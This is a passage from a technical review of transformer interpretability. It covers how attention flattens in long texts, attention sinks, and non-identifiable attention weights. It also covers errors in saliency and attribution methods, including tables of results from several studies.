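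$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{N} \le a_j \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{N}$$

As $N$ grows, every weight shrinks towards zero in proportion to $1/N$.

The rest of the proof shows why the scores must be bounded. A model has a finite vocabulary, so only finitely many vectors can enter the first layer. Feed-forward networks are continuous functions, which keep a bounded set of vectors bounded, and attention only takes weighted averages. The vectors in every layer are therefore bounded regardless of the text's length, and so are the queries, keys and scores.

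How soon a head flattens depends on the spread $\delta$. Veličković and colleagues ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, and found an average spread of 5.69 across its heads. At that spread and length, no token can get more than about 7% of the weight, even if all the others have the lowest possible score. The largest spread in the model was 14.78, which would allow one token to keep half the weight in texts of up to about 2.6 million tokens. The theorem explains why typical heads flatten in long texts, but it puts no practical limit on the sharpest ones at most lengths in use.

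They also trained a small network with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. On sets of 16, it was right 98.6% of the time, with nearly all its attention on the largest item. On larger sets, attention became more even and accuracy fell, to 81.3% with 256 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Heads in the first block of Gemma 2B also spread their attention more evenly (had higher entropy) when the model had to find the maximum of a longer list. In the small network, broader attention went with a failure to select the largest item, so the broader attention in Gemma may not mean that the model was comparing more numbers.

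Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, traced dilution to a model's output. Their 600-million-parameter model, BlockSearch, has to name the one document in its prompt that best answers a query. They trained it on sets of 256 documents and tested it on up to 10,000, about a million tokens. At layer 19, where the model selects its answer, they separated the attention output that came from the right document from the output that came from all the others. The table gives their results for web search queries. Its last column shows results for a conventional retriever, which scores each document separately.

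| Documents | Right document's share of layer 19 output | At least one head in layer 19 ranks it first | BlockSearch correct | Conventional retriever correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.91 | 98% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 51% | 43.8% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 33% | 18.8% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 8% | 0.2% | 20.2% |

The layer's total output shrank by only 36%. With 10,000 documents, it still produced a substantial vector, but nearly all of that vector was a blend of text irrelevant to the answer.

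Dilution doesn't explain the whole decline. The heads ranked the right document first less often as the set grew, and the conventional retriever, which has no softmax across documents, also became much less accurate. A larger set contains more plausible wrong answers. The gap between the last two columns is the part of the decline that needs another explanation.

Several remedies change the softmax. Scalable softmax multiplies the scores by $s \log N$, where $s$ is a constant, so that gaps between scores widen as the text grows. If the right document scores $\Delta$ above the rest, its weight is roughly

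$$\frac{1}{1 + N^{\,1 - s\Delta}}$$

which holds up as long as $s\Delta$ is greater than 1. In the earlier example, if $s$ is set so that the gap is still 5 at 100 tokens, the gap becomes 10 at 10,000 tokens and the favoured token gets 69% of the weight instead of 1.5%.

With 10,000 documents, this scaling raised BlockSearch's accuracy from 0.2% to about 17%. Keeping only the 256 documents with the highest scores in an earlier layer instead raised it to 18.8%, and combining the two raised it to about 20%, roughly level with the conventional retriever. Adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator raised it to only 2.5%, because a constant does not grow with the text. Even with the scaling, the right document received only 1.9% of the attention in layer 19, up from 0.18%. Attention therefore remained very broad even as accuracy rose, and a small amount on the right document was sometimes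 enough.

Veličković and colleagues tried a different correction, which sharpens a head's attention when its entropy is high. It raised accuracy on 1,024 items from 53.8% to 57.7%. They call the method ad hoc because their theorem still applies to it.

Sparse attention avoids the theorem by giving some tokens a weight of exactly zero. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replace softmax with a function called α-entmax:

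$$a_j = \big[(\alpha - 1)s_j - \tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The threshold $\tau$ makes the weights add up to 1, and the bracket turns any negative value into zero. With $\alpha = 2$, a token that scores 5 above the rest gets all the weight, whether there are 100 tokens or 10,000. The entropy then depends on how many tokens clear the threshold, not on the length of the text. A threshold can also exclude tokens that the model needs, so Vasylenko and colleagues let each head learn how sharp its cutoff should be. After training on texts of 64 tokens, their model looked up associated items with 95.3% accuracy in texts of 65,000 tokens. *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) uses the same function to select blocks of text in large language models, and reports accuracy comparable to full attention while skipping 75% of it.

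For ordinary softmax models, the simplest test for dilution is to add irrelevant text to the prompt. If the attention map broadens while the answer and the gaps between the raw scores stay the same, the broadening comes from the added length. Comparisons between prompts that need integration and those that don't should also use prompts of equal length.

### Attention that fetches almost nothing

An attention head's weights add up to 1 even when no token matches its query. Trained models commonly put the surplus weight on a token that carries little information, usually the first in the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that the first token had the highest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. The survey defines a sink by the mismatch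 between a token's weight and its contribution, so a high weight alone does not make a token a sink.

The contribution is small because the value vector is short. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compared value vectors in five open-weight models. The median length at the sink was between 5% and 30% of the length of a typical value vector in the same head. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) spells out the consequence with the triangle inequality:

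$$\Big\lVert \sum_j a_j v_j \Big\rVert \le \sum_j a_j \lVert v_j \rVert$$

A head that attends mainly to short vectors has a small output. Adding that output to the vector at the current position hardly changes that vector, so putting weight on a sink is close to switching the head off.

Sinks can distort measures of breadth in either direction. Let $a_1$ be the weight of the first token, and let $\tilde a$ be the weights of the other tokens after rescaling them to add up to 1. The entropy of the full map is

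$$H(a) = -a_1\log a_1 - (1-a_1)\log(1-a_1) + (1-a_1)\,H(\tilde a)$$

If an attention head gives 0.90 of its weight to the first token, the attention sink, and spreads the remaining 0.10 evenly over 50 other tokens, the effective number of attended tokens is 2.0 with the sink and 50 without it. The head therefore looks narrow or perfectly even depending on whether the analyst includes the sink.

*Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that average attention entropy in an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model was 1.21 nats with the first token and 2.61 without it. These values are equivalent to effective numbers of 3.4 and 13.6 tokens, so excluding the first token makes attention look four times as broad.

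Dropping the sink is reasonable when the aim is to see how a head divides its attention among the words of the text, but it discards information about how active the head is. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the output is approximately

$$o \approx (1 - a_1)\sum_{j \ge 2} \tilde a_j v_j$$

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives this form and describes the factor $1 - a_1$ as an implicit gate. In the example the gate is 0.10, so the head passes on only a tenth of the even mixture that the rescaled map shows. That mixture may be only what remains when nothing matches the head's query.

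Removing the first token can also leave other sinks in place. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found sinks at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 of a text in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. These sinks had ordinary key and value vectors in the early layers and began to resemble the first token around layer 22. Not all models have such late sinks.

Weighting each token by its value vector avoids having to decide in advance which tokens are sinks. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed replacing the attention weight $a_j$ with

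$$\lVert a_j f(x_j) \rVert$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the token's value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. This is the length of what the head actually adds to the layer's output on account of that token.

They applied the measure to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT gives high attention weights to punctuation and to special tokens, such as the one that separates two passages, but these tokens contributed little by the new measure. Higher weights tended to go with shorter vectors, strongly for the separator (a rank correlation of −0.69), less so for punctuation (−0.25), and hardly at all for ordinary tokens (−0.06). Common words also contributed less because their vectors were shorter, not because their weights were lower. Across words, rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length and 0.06 with attention weight.

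The correction may broaden or narrow a map. If one token has most of the weight but a short vector, discounting it broadens the map. Suppose instead that a head gives 0.25 to each of four tokens, and three of them are punctuation marks with vectors a tenth as long as the fourth's. The corrected shares are 0.77 for the fourth token and 0.08 for each of the others, so most of the output came from one token, although the raw map suggested a mixture of four. The effective number falls from 4 to 2.2.

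Vector length matters less once the first token is excluded. In *Contribution Weights*, weighting the remaining tokens by vector length lowered the entropy only from 2.61 to 2.58 nats. Accounting for direction as well lowered it to 2.27. Direction matters because a long vector contributes little to the final output if it points away from the others, and two opposed vectors can cancel.

Direct measurements suggest that most sinks contribute little to the output. In several vision-language models, *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output vector's length. Deleting their contribution barely changed the output's direction. Gemma 4 was an exception. Some of its layers attend only to nearby tokens and cannot reach the sink in the text. In those layers, the image sinks had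 value vectors of ordinary length, so high attention to them does affect the output.

A short vector can also matter if the same one is added to every token's output. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that handle several kinds of media, describes the sink's contribution as a bias of this kind. Rotating the heads' outputs towards the sink's value vector improved performance. A constant bias may help the model, but it does not combine information from the text.

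### Different weights with the same output

Suppose three tokens have the same value vector, $v$. The head outputs $v$ whether its weights are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 or 1/3 each. The effective number of tokens is 1.1 in the first case and 3 in the second, but later layers receive only the output, so this difference cannot affect them.

Different attention maps can produce the same output even when the value vectors differ. If three tokens have values of −1, 0 and 1, a head that puts 0.98 on the middle token and 0.01 on each of the others outputs 0. So does a head that puts 0.02 on the middle token and 0.49 on each of the others. The first map appears to select a single token, and the second appears to balance two opposites.

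Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, prove that this freedom exists in any sufficiently long text. Let $\tilde a_j$ be a change in the weight of token $j$. The output stays the same, and the weights still add up to 1, if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde a_j v_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde a_j = 0$$

If each value vector has $d_v$ numbers, a change to a head's $N$ attention weights must satisfy $d_v + 1$ equations to keep the output the same and the weights summing to 1. There are at least $N - d_v - 1$ independent ways to do this. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a small enough change leaves all of them positive. The weights are called non-identifiable when different weights give the same output. In BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so this happens for every text of more than 65 tokens. For a head with 128-dimensional value vectors and a text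 of 10,000 tokens, there are at least 9,871 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output.

The proof does not show that the alternative weights are much broader or narrower than the originals, or that the model could have produced them. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model could produce such alternatives in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*. A head's table of scores has one row for each position and is the product of its queries and keys, so its rank (the number of independent rows) cannot exceed the length of a key vector, which was 64 in their model. They sampled film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and constructed 1,000 random alternative sets of weights for each. Every set would have required a table of higher rank than the head could produce. They conclude that attention weights are more identifiable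 than Brunner and colleagues had implied, though still not always unique. Because the alternatives were random, the search may have missed ones that the head could produce.

#### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed to discard the part of an attention map that makes no difference to the output. They stack the transformed value vectors into a matrix $T$, one row per token, and split the weights into two perpendicular parts:

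$$a = a^{\parallel} + a^{\perp}, \qquad a^{\parallel}\,T = 0$$

The remaining part, $a^{\perp}$, is the effective attention. In BERT, it was identical to raw attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and the correlation between the two fell as texts grew longer. Raw attention peaked on the separator token in the middle layers, but effective attention did not, which is consistent with what Kobayashi and colleagues later found from vector lengths. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, also found that effective attention was less associated with the separator when they used BERT for a range of language tasks.

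Effective attention is less helpful for judging breadth. For the three tokens with identical values, it turns both maps into 1/3, 1/3, 1/3. The two maps should be treated alike because they have the same output, but both become broad. The projection finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give the right output, and spreading weight over interchangeable tokens lowers that sum. Naim and Asher (2024) observe in *On explaining with attention matrices* that effective attention is generally more uniform than raw attention. An even effective map may therefore mean only that several tokens carry the same information.

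Their main objection is that effective weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. For example, if the values are −1, 0 and 1, raw weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become effective weights of 0.485, 0 and −0.485. Attention entropy is undefined for such weights. Brunner and colleagues had acknowledged the problem and suggested that the signs might be informative.

Naim and Asher offer a variant called efficient attention, whose weights sum to 1. They present a proof that these weights are never negative, but the same example contradicts it, giving weights of about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. Anyone measuring the breadth of either kind of map has to decide how to treat the signs, as with saliency scores.

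A more direct check is to change a token. Suppose three votes are all for A, with a value of +1 each. A head that attends evenly to the votes and a head that puts 0.98 of its attention on the first vote both output 1. If the third vote changes to B, with a value of −1, and the attention weights stay the same, the even head's output falls to 0.33 and the narrow head's only to 0.98. Only the even head depended substantially on all three votes, but the original output could not show this because different weights can produce the same output (non-identifiability).

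### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers already disagreed about what attention weights explain before these results on transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested models on a range of language tasks. They found that attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce equivalent predictions. They concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations. If so, the breadth of an attention map doesn't explain much either.

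Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had adjusted each attention weight as if it were independent of the model parameters that compute it. Their search shows that a different attention map can leave a prediction nearly unchanged, but not that a trained model would ever produce that map. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to reach similar predictions with different attention. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), they accepted part of the first finding but concluded that the earlier work had not disproved that attention is useful for interpretation. The first finding is also open to doubt because gradient scores may be noisy.

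The dispute mainly concerned recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top, not transformers. A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time and updates a running summary, so the vector at each word already contains information from the surrounding text before it reaches the attention layer. Moving weight from one word to another may then change the output little, for much the same reason as with tokens that share a value vector. A transformer has many attention heads in many layers, and its later layers depend on the output of earlier ones, so the results do not carry over directly.

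Wiegreffe and Pinter also replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones, and on some classification tasks the predictions hardly changed. Naim and Asher point out that a text may offer several clues that would each be enough on their own, such as several favourable passages in a film review. A model that attends evenly to such a review draws on all of the passages, but it might have reached the same verdict from one.

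## How attribution methods produce broad saliency maps

A saliency score estimates how much a token influenced the output. Attribution methods make errors in these estimates, so a saliency map can be broad because many tokens influenced the output or because the method wrongly scored irrelevant tokens as influential. These errors weaken broad saliency maps as evidence of integration, though in principle they should be better evidence than broad attention because saliency scores estimate influence.

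### Small errors and absolute values

Suppose an answer depends on ten tokens in a text of 1,000, and an attribution method correctly gives each of the ten a score of 1. The other 990 should score 0, but the method gives each of them +0.02 or −0.02 at random. These errors mostly cancel when added, leaving a typical total of about 0.6. If the analyst takes absolute values before converting scores to shares, the errors add up to 19.8. The ten relevant tokens then hold only a third of the total, and the effective number of tokens is about 400.

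More generally, if the relevant tokens have a total score of $S$ and the $N$ irrelevant tokens have an average absolute error of $\varepsilon$, then

$$\text{share of the relevant tokens} = \frac{S}{S + N\varepsilon}$$

In a text of 10,000 tokens, the ten relevant ones would hold 5%, although no single error has grown.

Gradients are prone to such errors because they measure the output's rate of change at a single point. If a token contributes $0.01\sin(200x)$ to the output, it can never change the output by more than 0.02, yet its gradient can be as large as 2. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) adds that gradient methods treat the model as locally linear, so their errors may accumulate through its layers.

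Summing the absolute values of a gradient's components can also turn noise into apparent influence. If each of 4,096 components is +0.001 or −0.001 at random, their absolute values sum to 4.1, but their signed sum is typically about 0.06. Signed methods, such as *DeltaTrace* (2026), let errors cancel, although real influences in opposite directions can cancel too.

### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients avoids relying on a single point by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline input $B$ to the real input $X$. In theory, the scores $A_i$ add up to the difference between the two outputs:

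$$\sum_i A_i = f(X) - f(B)$$

The baseline determines which tokens can receive a score. If it is all zero vectors, every token differs from it, and the method divides the difference in the model's output among all of them, including punctuation and formatting. If the baseline is the same sentence with one city's name replaced, every token outside the name gets exactly zero, so the map is narrow no matter how many words the model used.

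In practice, integrated gradients scores may not sum to the change in the model's output. Nguyen (2026) tested the method on OLMoE-1B-7B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*. The choice of subnetworks can change abruptly along the integration path, and gradients do not capture these jumps. Even with 200 steps, the median gap between the summed scores and the actual change in output was 47% of that change. Holding the choice of subnetworks fixed reduced the gap to 17%.

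The token ranking was still useful. For 91% of predictions, the output fell faster when Nguyen removed high-scoring tokens first than with random orderings. A method can therefore rank tokens fairly well and still get their scores wrong, and the breadth of a saliency map depends on those scores.

### The needle-in-a-haystack test

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of a saliency map falls on irrelevant text. They hid a sentence such as 'The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is "Yin"' in a long passage of unrelated prose, placed general instructions before it and asked for the password at the end. After checking that the model answered correctly, they scored every token for its influence on the word "Yin". Their hit ratio is the share of the total score that falls on the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question.

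The paper gives the number of existing methods as both six and seven. One graph shows seven, for Llama 2 7B and texts of up to 4,000 tokens. The full results cover three models and omit attention rollout, which multiplies attention maps across layers. The table shows the share of the score that falls on irrelevant text for Mistral 7B, averaged over different positions of the hidden sentence.

| Method | Basis of the score | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
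| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal scores | The same score for every token | 93% | 98% | 99% |
| Gradient norm | Size of the gradient | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Gradient times input | Gradient multiplied by the token's vector | 86% | 97% | 98% |
| TokenSHAP | Shapley values estimated from sampled subsets of tokens | 84% | 90% | 96% |
| TDD | Shifts in the vocabulary probabilities implied by internal vectors | 87% | 91% | 96% |
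| AtMan | Effect of altering attention to the token | 80% | 87% | 97% |
| AT2 | Attention weights, with the importance of each head learned from ablations | 80% | 86% | 94% |
| Attention bias optimisation | Extra attention that makes the answer more likely | 55% | 72% | 85% |

The task requires retrieving one short sentence, but at 10,000 tokens every existing method assigned between 94% and 99% of the score to irrelevant text, in Mistral and in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Anyone who took these maps as evidence of integration would conclude that the model had drawn on thousands of words.

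Irrelevant text took a larger share of the total score in the longer text because there was much more of it, as in the formula above. The relevant parts made up 7.2% of the text at 1,000 tokens and 0.72% at 10,000. Zhang and colleagues describe the trend as a collapse in accuracy, but the methods did not get worse at distinguishing relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. Under AT2, the average relevant token scored about 3 times as much as the average irrelevant one in the shorter text and about 8 times as much in the longer one.

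The errors were also unevenly spread. A heat map of AT2's scores shows substantial weight on common function words and punctuation in the irrelevant passage. Some of this score may reflect a real influence. Zhang and colleagues assume that the irrelevant text has no effect on the answer, but extra text dilutes attention and can make the answer slightly less certain, so even an exact attribution method might give it a small score.

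#### Attention bias optimisation

Zhang and colleagues drew their proposed alternative from an experiment with three contradictory passwords, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin". The model tended to choose the first. As they added increasingly large constants to the attention scores of the sentence containing "Vin", the probability of that answer rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model switched to it.

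Attention bias optimisation finds such constants automatically. It gives each token $i$ an adjustable bias $\alpha_i$, which it adds to the token's attention scores in every head and layer. Over 50 to 200 steps, it adjusts the biases to minimise

$$-\log p_\alpha(y) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

where $p_\alpha(y)$ is the probability of the answer with the biases in place, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes each bias into the range from 0 to 1. The second term penalises large biases, so only tokens that help to produce the answer should keep one. The final biases are the saliency scores.

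At 10,000 tokens, the method put about 15% of the score on the relevant text, nearly three times the share of the best existing method, but the rest still fell on irrelevant text. Its maps are narrower partly by design, because a larger $\lambda$ favours fewer high scores. The method also measures what would help the model, which may differ from what the model used. In one maths problem, the model failed to use the word "remaining" and gave the wrong answer. Adding a bias to that word by hand corrected the answer, so the method could give a high score to a word the model had barely used.

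Zhang and colleagues also tested the methods by deleting the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts. With 95% of the tokens deleted, Qwen3-14B answered 51.2% of questions correctly when the deletions were based on the new method's scores and 36.2% when they were based on AT2's. With only half deleted, accuracy was 79.6% for the gradient norm, close to the new method's 81.7%. Yet on the hidden-password test, the gradient norm had spread its scores almost as widely as a method that treats all tokens alike. A map can therefore identify many of the tokens a model did not need even when it is too broad to show which ones the model relied on.

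### Comparing attributions with chance

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tests whether the tokens an attribution method scores highest matter more than tokens picked at random. The test keeps the top 20% of a text's tokens, removes the rest and measures how much of the prediction remains. It then does the same with 50 random selections of equal size. The win rate is the share of random selections that preserve less of the prediction than the method's selection does.

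In one example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a probability of 0.78. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive", the words with the most attention, gives 0.72, and an empty input gives 0.50. The two words therefore preserve $(0.72 - 0.50)/(0.78 - 0.50)$, or 79%, of the effect. If they preserve more of the effect than 46 of 50 random word selections, the win rate is 92%.

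Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient scores in 56 combinations, covering seven language models and four English tasks. In 18 of them, nearly a third, the win rate was below 50%. Gradients accounted for 14 of the 18, often because they gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. In the film example, gradient scores were highest for "a" and "movie". But most of these failures were mild, since only two win rates were below 40% and ties counted as losses.

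The results also depended on how Basu and Chakraborty removed words. On a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate for attention in Llama 3.2 was 86.4% when they deleted the other words and 42.6% when they replaced them with text from other examples. For Qwen 2.5, it was about 77% either way. Win rates had almost no correlation with how well the highlighted words matched those chosen by people, so readers cannot judge a map by whether it looks sensible.

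A low win rate is hard to interpret when the evidence really is broad. If an answer depends equally on every word, as in a vote count, any fifth of the text is as informative as any other. Even a perfect attribution method would then do no better than chance, so a test that keeps a fixed fraction of the words cannot distinguish it from a method that assigns scores at random.

### Separating broad evidence from unselective scores

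Varying the fraction of words kept gives more information. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, build on two existing measures that treat each saliency score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as a probability:

- Soft-NS, or normalised soft sufficiency, keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. It is high if the model's next-word probabilities stay close to the original ones.
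- Soft-NC, or normalised soft comprehensiveness, removes each word with a probability equal to its score. It is high if the next-word probabilities change a lot.

Both measures compare the change with the effect of blanking out the whole input. Blanking out a word replaces its vector with zeros but keeps its position.

The original measures favour broad maps because a method that gives high scores everywhere keeps more words. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while six established methods kept between 8 and 21. The random scores had a Soft-NS of 0.132, higher than any of the six methods.

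Huang and Chan correct for this by making every method keep the same expected fraction of words, $\pi$. They raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of words. Take two maps of a four-word text, one with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the other with 0.8 for every word. The narrow map would keep 1.2 words on average and the even map 3.2. If $\pi$ is 0.3, the narrow map needs no change, while a power of about 5.4 reduces each score in the even map to 0.3. Both now keep 1.2 words on average, but the narrow map keeps the first word 90% of the time and the even map only 30%. The narrow map will do better if the first word decides the answer. If another word does, it will do worse.

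The last step is to repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and plot the results. A method has found compact evidence if Soft-NS is high when $\pi$ is small, since a few words are enough to preserve the prediction. It has found broad evidence if Soft-NC stays high across the range, since removing high-scoring words keeps changing the prediction. Dense but unselective scores may look just as broad on a map, but they do not identify which words to keep and should do no better than random scores.

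Random scores were the most even and had the lowest average Soft-NS on both models tested. Soft-NC separated random scores from the eight real methods less clearly, and on one model random scores beat three of them. Most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models needed that much context or the methods had ranked the most important words wrongly.

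Grad-ELLM had the highest average Soft-NC of the methods compared in the paper that introduced it. It combines gradients with a loosened form of attention, replacing the softmax weights with rescaled matching scores to avoid sharp peaks. Its maps are therefore broad partly by design, although the Soft-NC results suggest that the extra words they highlight include useful ones.

### When the model's own words count as input

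Language models write one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, a saliency map of the answer divides the attribution score between the prompt and the reasoning.

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with a task that requires following a chain of variables through a long text. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the attribution score rose from about 80% to over 90%. When the model answered directly, 26% of the relevant prompt tokens ranked in the top 10% of the prompt, compared with less than 10% when it reasoned first. These numbers come from a single example, so they show that the problem can occur but not how large it usually is.

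Their method, FlashTrace, follows the influence back in stages. It first scores the prompt and the reasoning for their contribution to the answer. It then scores the prompt and the reasoning again for their contribution to the reasoning tokens that mattered most. The final prompt scores combine the two passes:

$$w_{\text{prompt}} = w^{(0)}_{\text{prompt}} + \rho\, w^{(1)}_{\text{prompt}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share that the reasoning received in the first pass. If the prompt gets 0.10 of the score in the first pass and 0.40 in the second, its total is $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.40$, or 0.46.

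FlashTrace recovered 51% of the relevant tokens for a chain of ten variables, compared with 17% for the best alternative. Working backwards may not be the reason for this gap, because FlashTrace also handles multi-token answers differently. Pan and colleagues tested FlashTrace with and without the second pass on another set of questions, and the two versions scored almost the same on deletion tests. They also acknowledge that FlashTrace works best when the evidence is localised. When many tokens each contribute a little, it spreads the score thinly and can leave important ones out of the top ranks.

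One-step attribution also often misses indirect sources in conversations. In *Tokengeist* (2026), a study of multi-turn exchanges, it assigned any score to fewer than 20% of the true source messages two steps back. Tracing each intermediate message to its own sources kept the figure above 50%.

Nguyen argues that a saliency score has no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies what question they are asking. The "attribution contract" sets out five choices: the quantity to explain, what to hold fixed, which output to explain, how the model generates it, and which tokens can receive a score. For example, a model translating "The dog is black" into French writes "Le chien est" before "noir". Those three words help predict that an adjective comes next, but "black" explains which adjective. Scoring the French words along with the prompt therefore addresses a different question from scoring the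 prompt alone.

Nguyen measured attribution scores on 120 factual questions. When every earlier token could receive a score, 36% of the total went to formatting tokens, 29% to the model's own earlier output, 25% to the question and 10% to the general instructions. The effective number of groups is 3.7, which makes the model appear to draw on many sources, even though only a quarter of the score went to the question.

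Nguyen then held the model's earlier output fixed and scored only the prompt. The new ranking of the prompt tokens had a correlation of only 0.63 with the old one. Switching from the answer's logit to its probability or log-probability also reordered the tokens. Two maps of the same prediction can therefore differ solely because the analyst held different things fixed or used a different output measure.

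### Chain-of-thought prompting and saliency

An early study of reasoning prompts shows how these problems affect the inference from broad saliency to integrative reasoning. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of prompt in *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*. Both contained eight worked examples, but the chain-of-thought version included a short explanation before each answer, which encouraged the model to write one too. The largest model tested, GPT-J, had 6 billion parameters. Each of the four tasks (film reviews, coin flips, school maths and common sense) had 50 questions.

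Wu and colleagues scored every token before the final answer, using gradient norms and gradient times input. They expected chain-of-thought prompting to increase the scores of the relevant words in the question. For GPT-J, it lowered those scores on all four tasks with every scoring method. A heat map of one film review showed earlier tokens becoming relatively more important with chain-of-thought prompting. With ordinary prompting, the highest scores were on the tokens just before the answer.

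Wu and colleagues suggest that the scores were lower because the model had to spread its attention over a longer text. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model made wider use of the question. Gradients do not have to add up to a fixed total, so extra words don't automatically reduce them. But part of a token's gradient passes through attention weights, which a longer text can dilute.

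The model may also have relied partly on its explanation instead of the question. If it has just written that a phrase is "positively" connoted, it can read the answer from that sentence. In the heat map, the gradient-norm scores gave "positively" special weight. Wu and colleagues checked GPT-J's explanations of the film reviews by hand and found that the model answered correctly in 30 of the 38 cases with a sound explanation and in only 2 of the 12 others. This pattern is consistent with the answer depending on the explanation, although difficult reviews could also have caused errors in both.

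The question could still matter a great deal in that case, because it shapes the explanation. A gradient computed on the finished text treats the explanation as fixed, so it misses this indirect influence. Neither lower scores on the question nor a flatter map therefore shows whether the model used the question more or less. "Earlier tokens" is also a loose category, since it includes the worked examples and the start of the explanation. The heat map covers only one question.

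Chain-of-thought prompting also made the scores more stable when Wu and colleagues reworded the questions, though not for every model and task. They interpreted this as more consistent use of the question, but smaller scores naturally vary less in absolute terms. Reasoning also did not improve with the change on most tasks. GPT-J's accuracy on film reviews rose from 50% to 64%, but on the maths problems it rose only from one correct answer in 50 to two.

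Researchers could separate the effect of length from the effect of reasoning by replacing the explanation with irrelevant text of the same length and checking whether the question's scores fall as far. To include the question's indirect influence through the explanation, they could change a fact in the question, let the model write a new explanation and check whether the answer changes.

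## Broad and narrow attention in chains of reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, later steps often depend on several earlier ones, so if broad attention ever reflects integration, it should do so here. The best evidence that it does is Li and colleagues' finding that training on the tokens with the broadest attention sometimes helped a model solve harder problems. *Thought Anchors* provides the main evidence against this, from attention heads that focus on just a few sentences.

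### Anchor and explorer tokens

Li and colleagues studied models trained to solve maths problems with reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to each problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the tokens in correct responses more likely and those in incorrect responses less likely. Every token in a response gets the same reward, although some must have mattered more than others.

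They measured normalised attention entropy in layer 20 of Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model from Alibaba. In each response, they called the 20% of tokens with the lowest entropy "anchors" and the 20% with the highest "explorers". They interpret anchors as tokens that continue a calculation or confirm a result, which requires only a few earlier tokens, and explorers as tokens that combine several intermediate results or check distant steps against each other.

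Two illustrations support the interpretation that broad attention accompanies integration, though each covers only a single response. In a heat map of one explorer, attention covers operators, intermediate results and quantities from the problem. In a response that solves an equation, attention entropy is high while the model sets up the problem, falls during routine algebra and rises again when the model uses a result in the next step.

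Li and colleagues also found that it takes more positions to account for the same share of attention for explorers than for anchors, but this follows almost directly from how they chose the tokens. The training results are more informative because the definition of an explorer doesn't guarantee that it will be useful to learn from.

### Training on anchors or explorers alone

In the main experiment, the model wrote complete responses but learned from only one group of tokens. The table gives its accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school competition, and its average accuracy over AIME and three other sets of maths problems. In the last two rows, the model learned from all the tokens, but with different weights.

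| Tokens used in training | AIME | Average of four sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All tokens | 5.83% | 34.39% |
| Random 20% | 8.12% | 33.70% |
| Anchors | 5.60% | 31.72% |
| Explorers, all eight runs | 4.62% | 22.10% |
| Explorers, the three runs that did not collapse | 12.31% | 35.80% |
| All tokens, weighted by entropy in layer 20 | 9.75% | 37.15% |
| All tokens, weighted by entropy in layer 8 | 7.37% | 37.40% |

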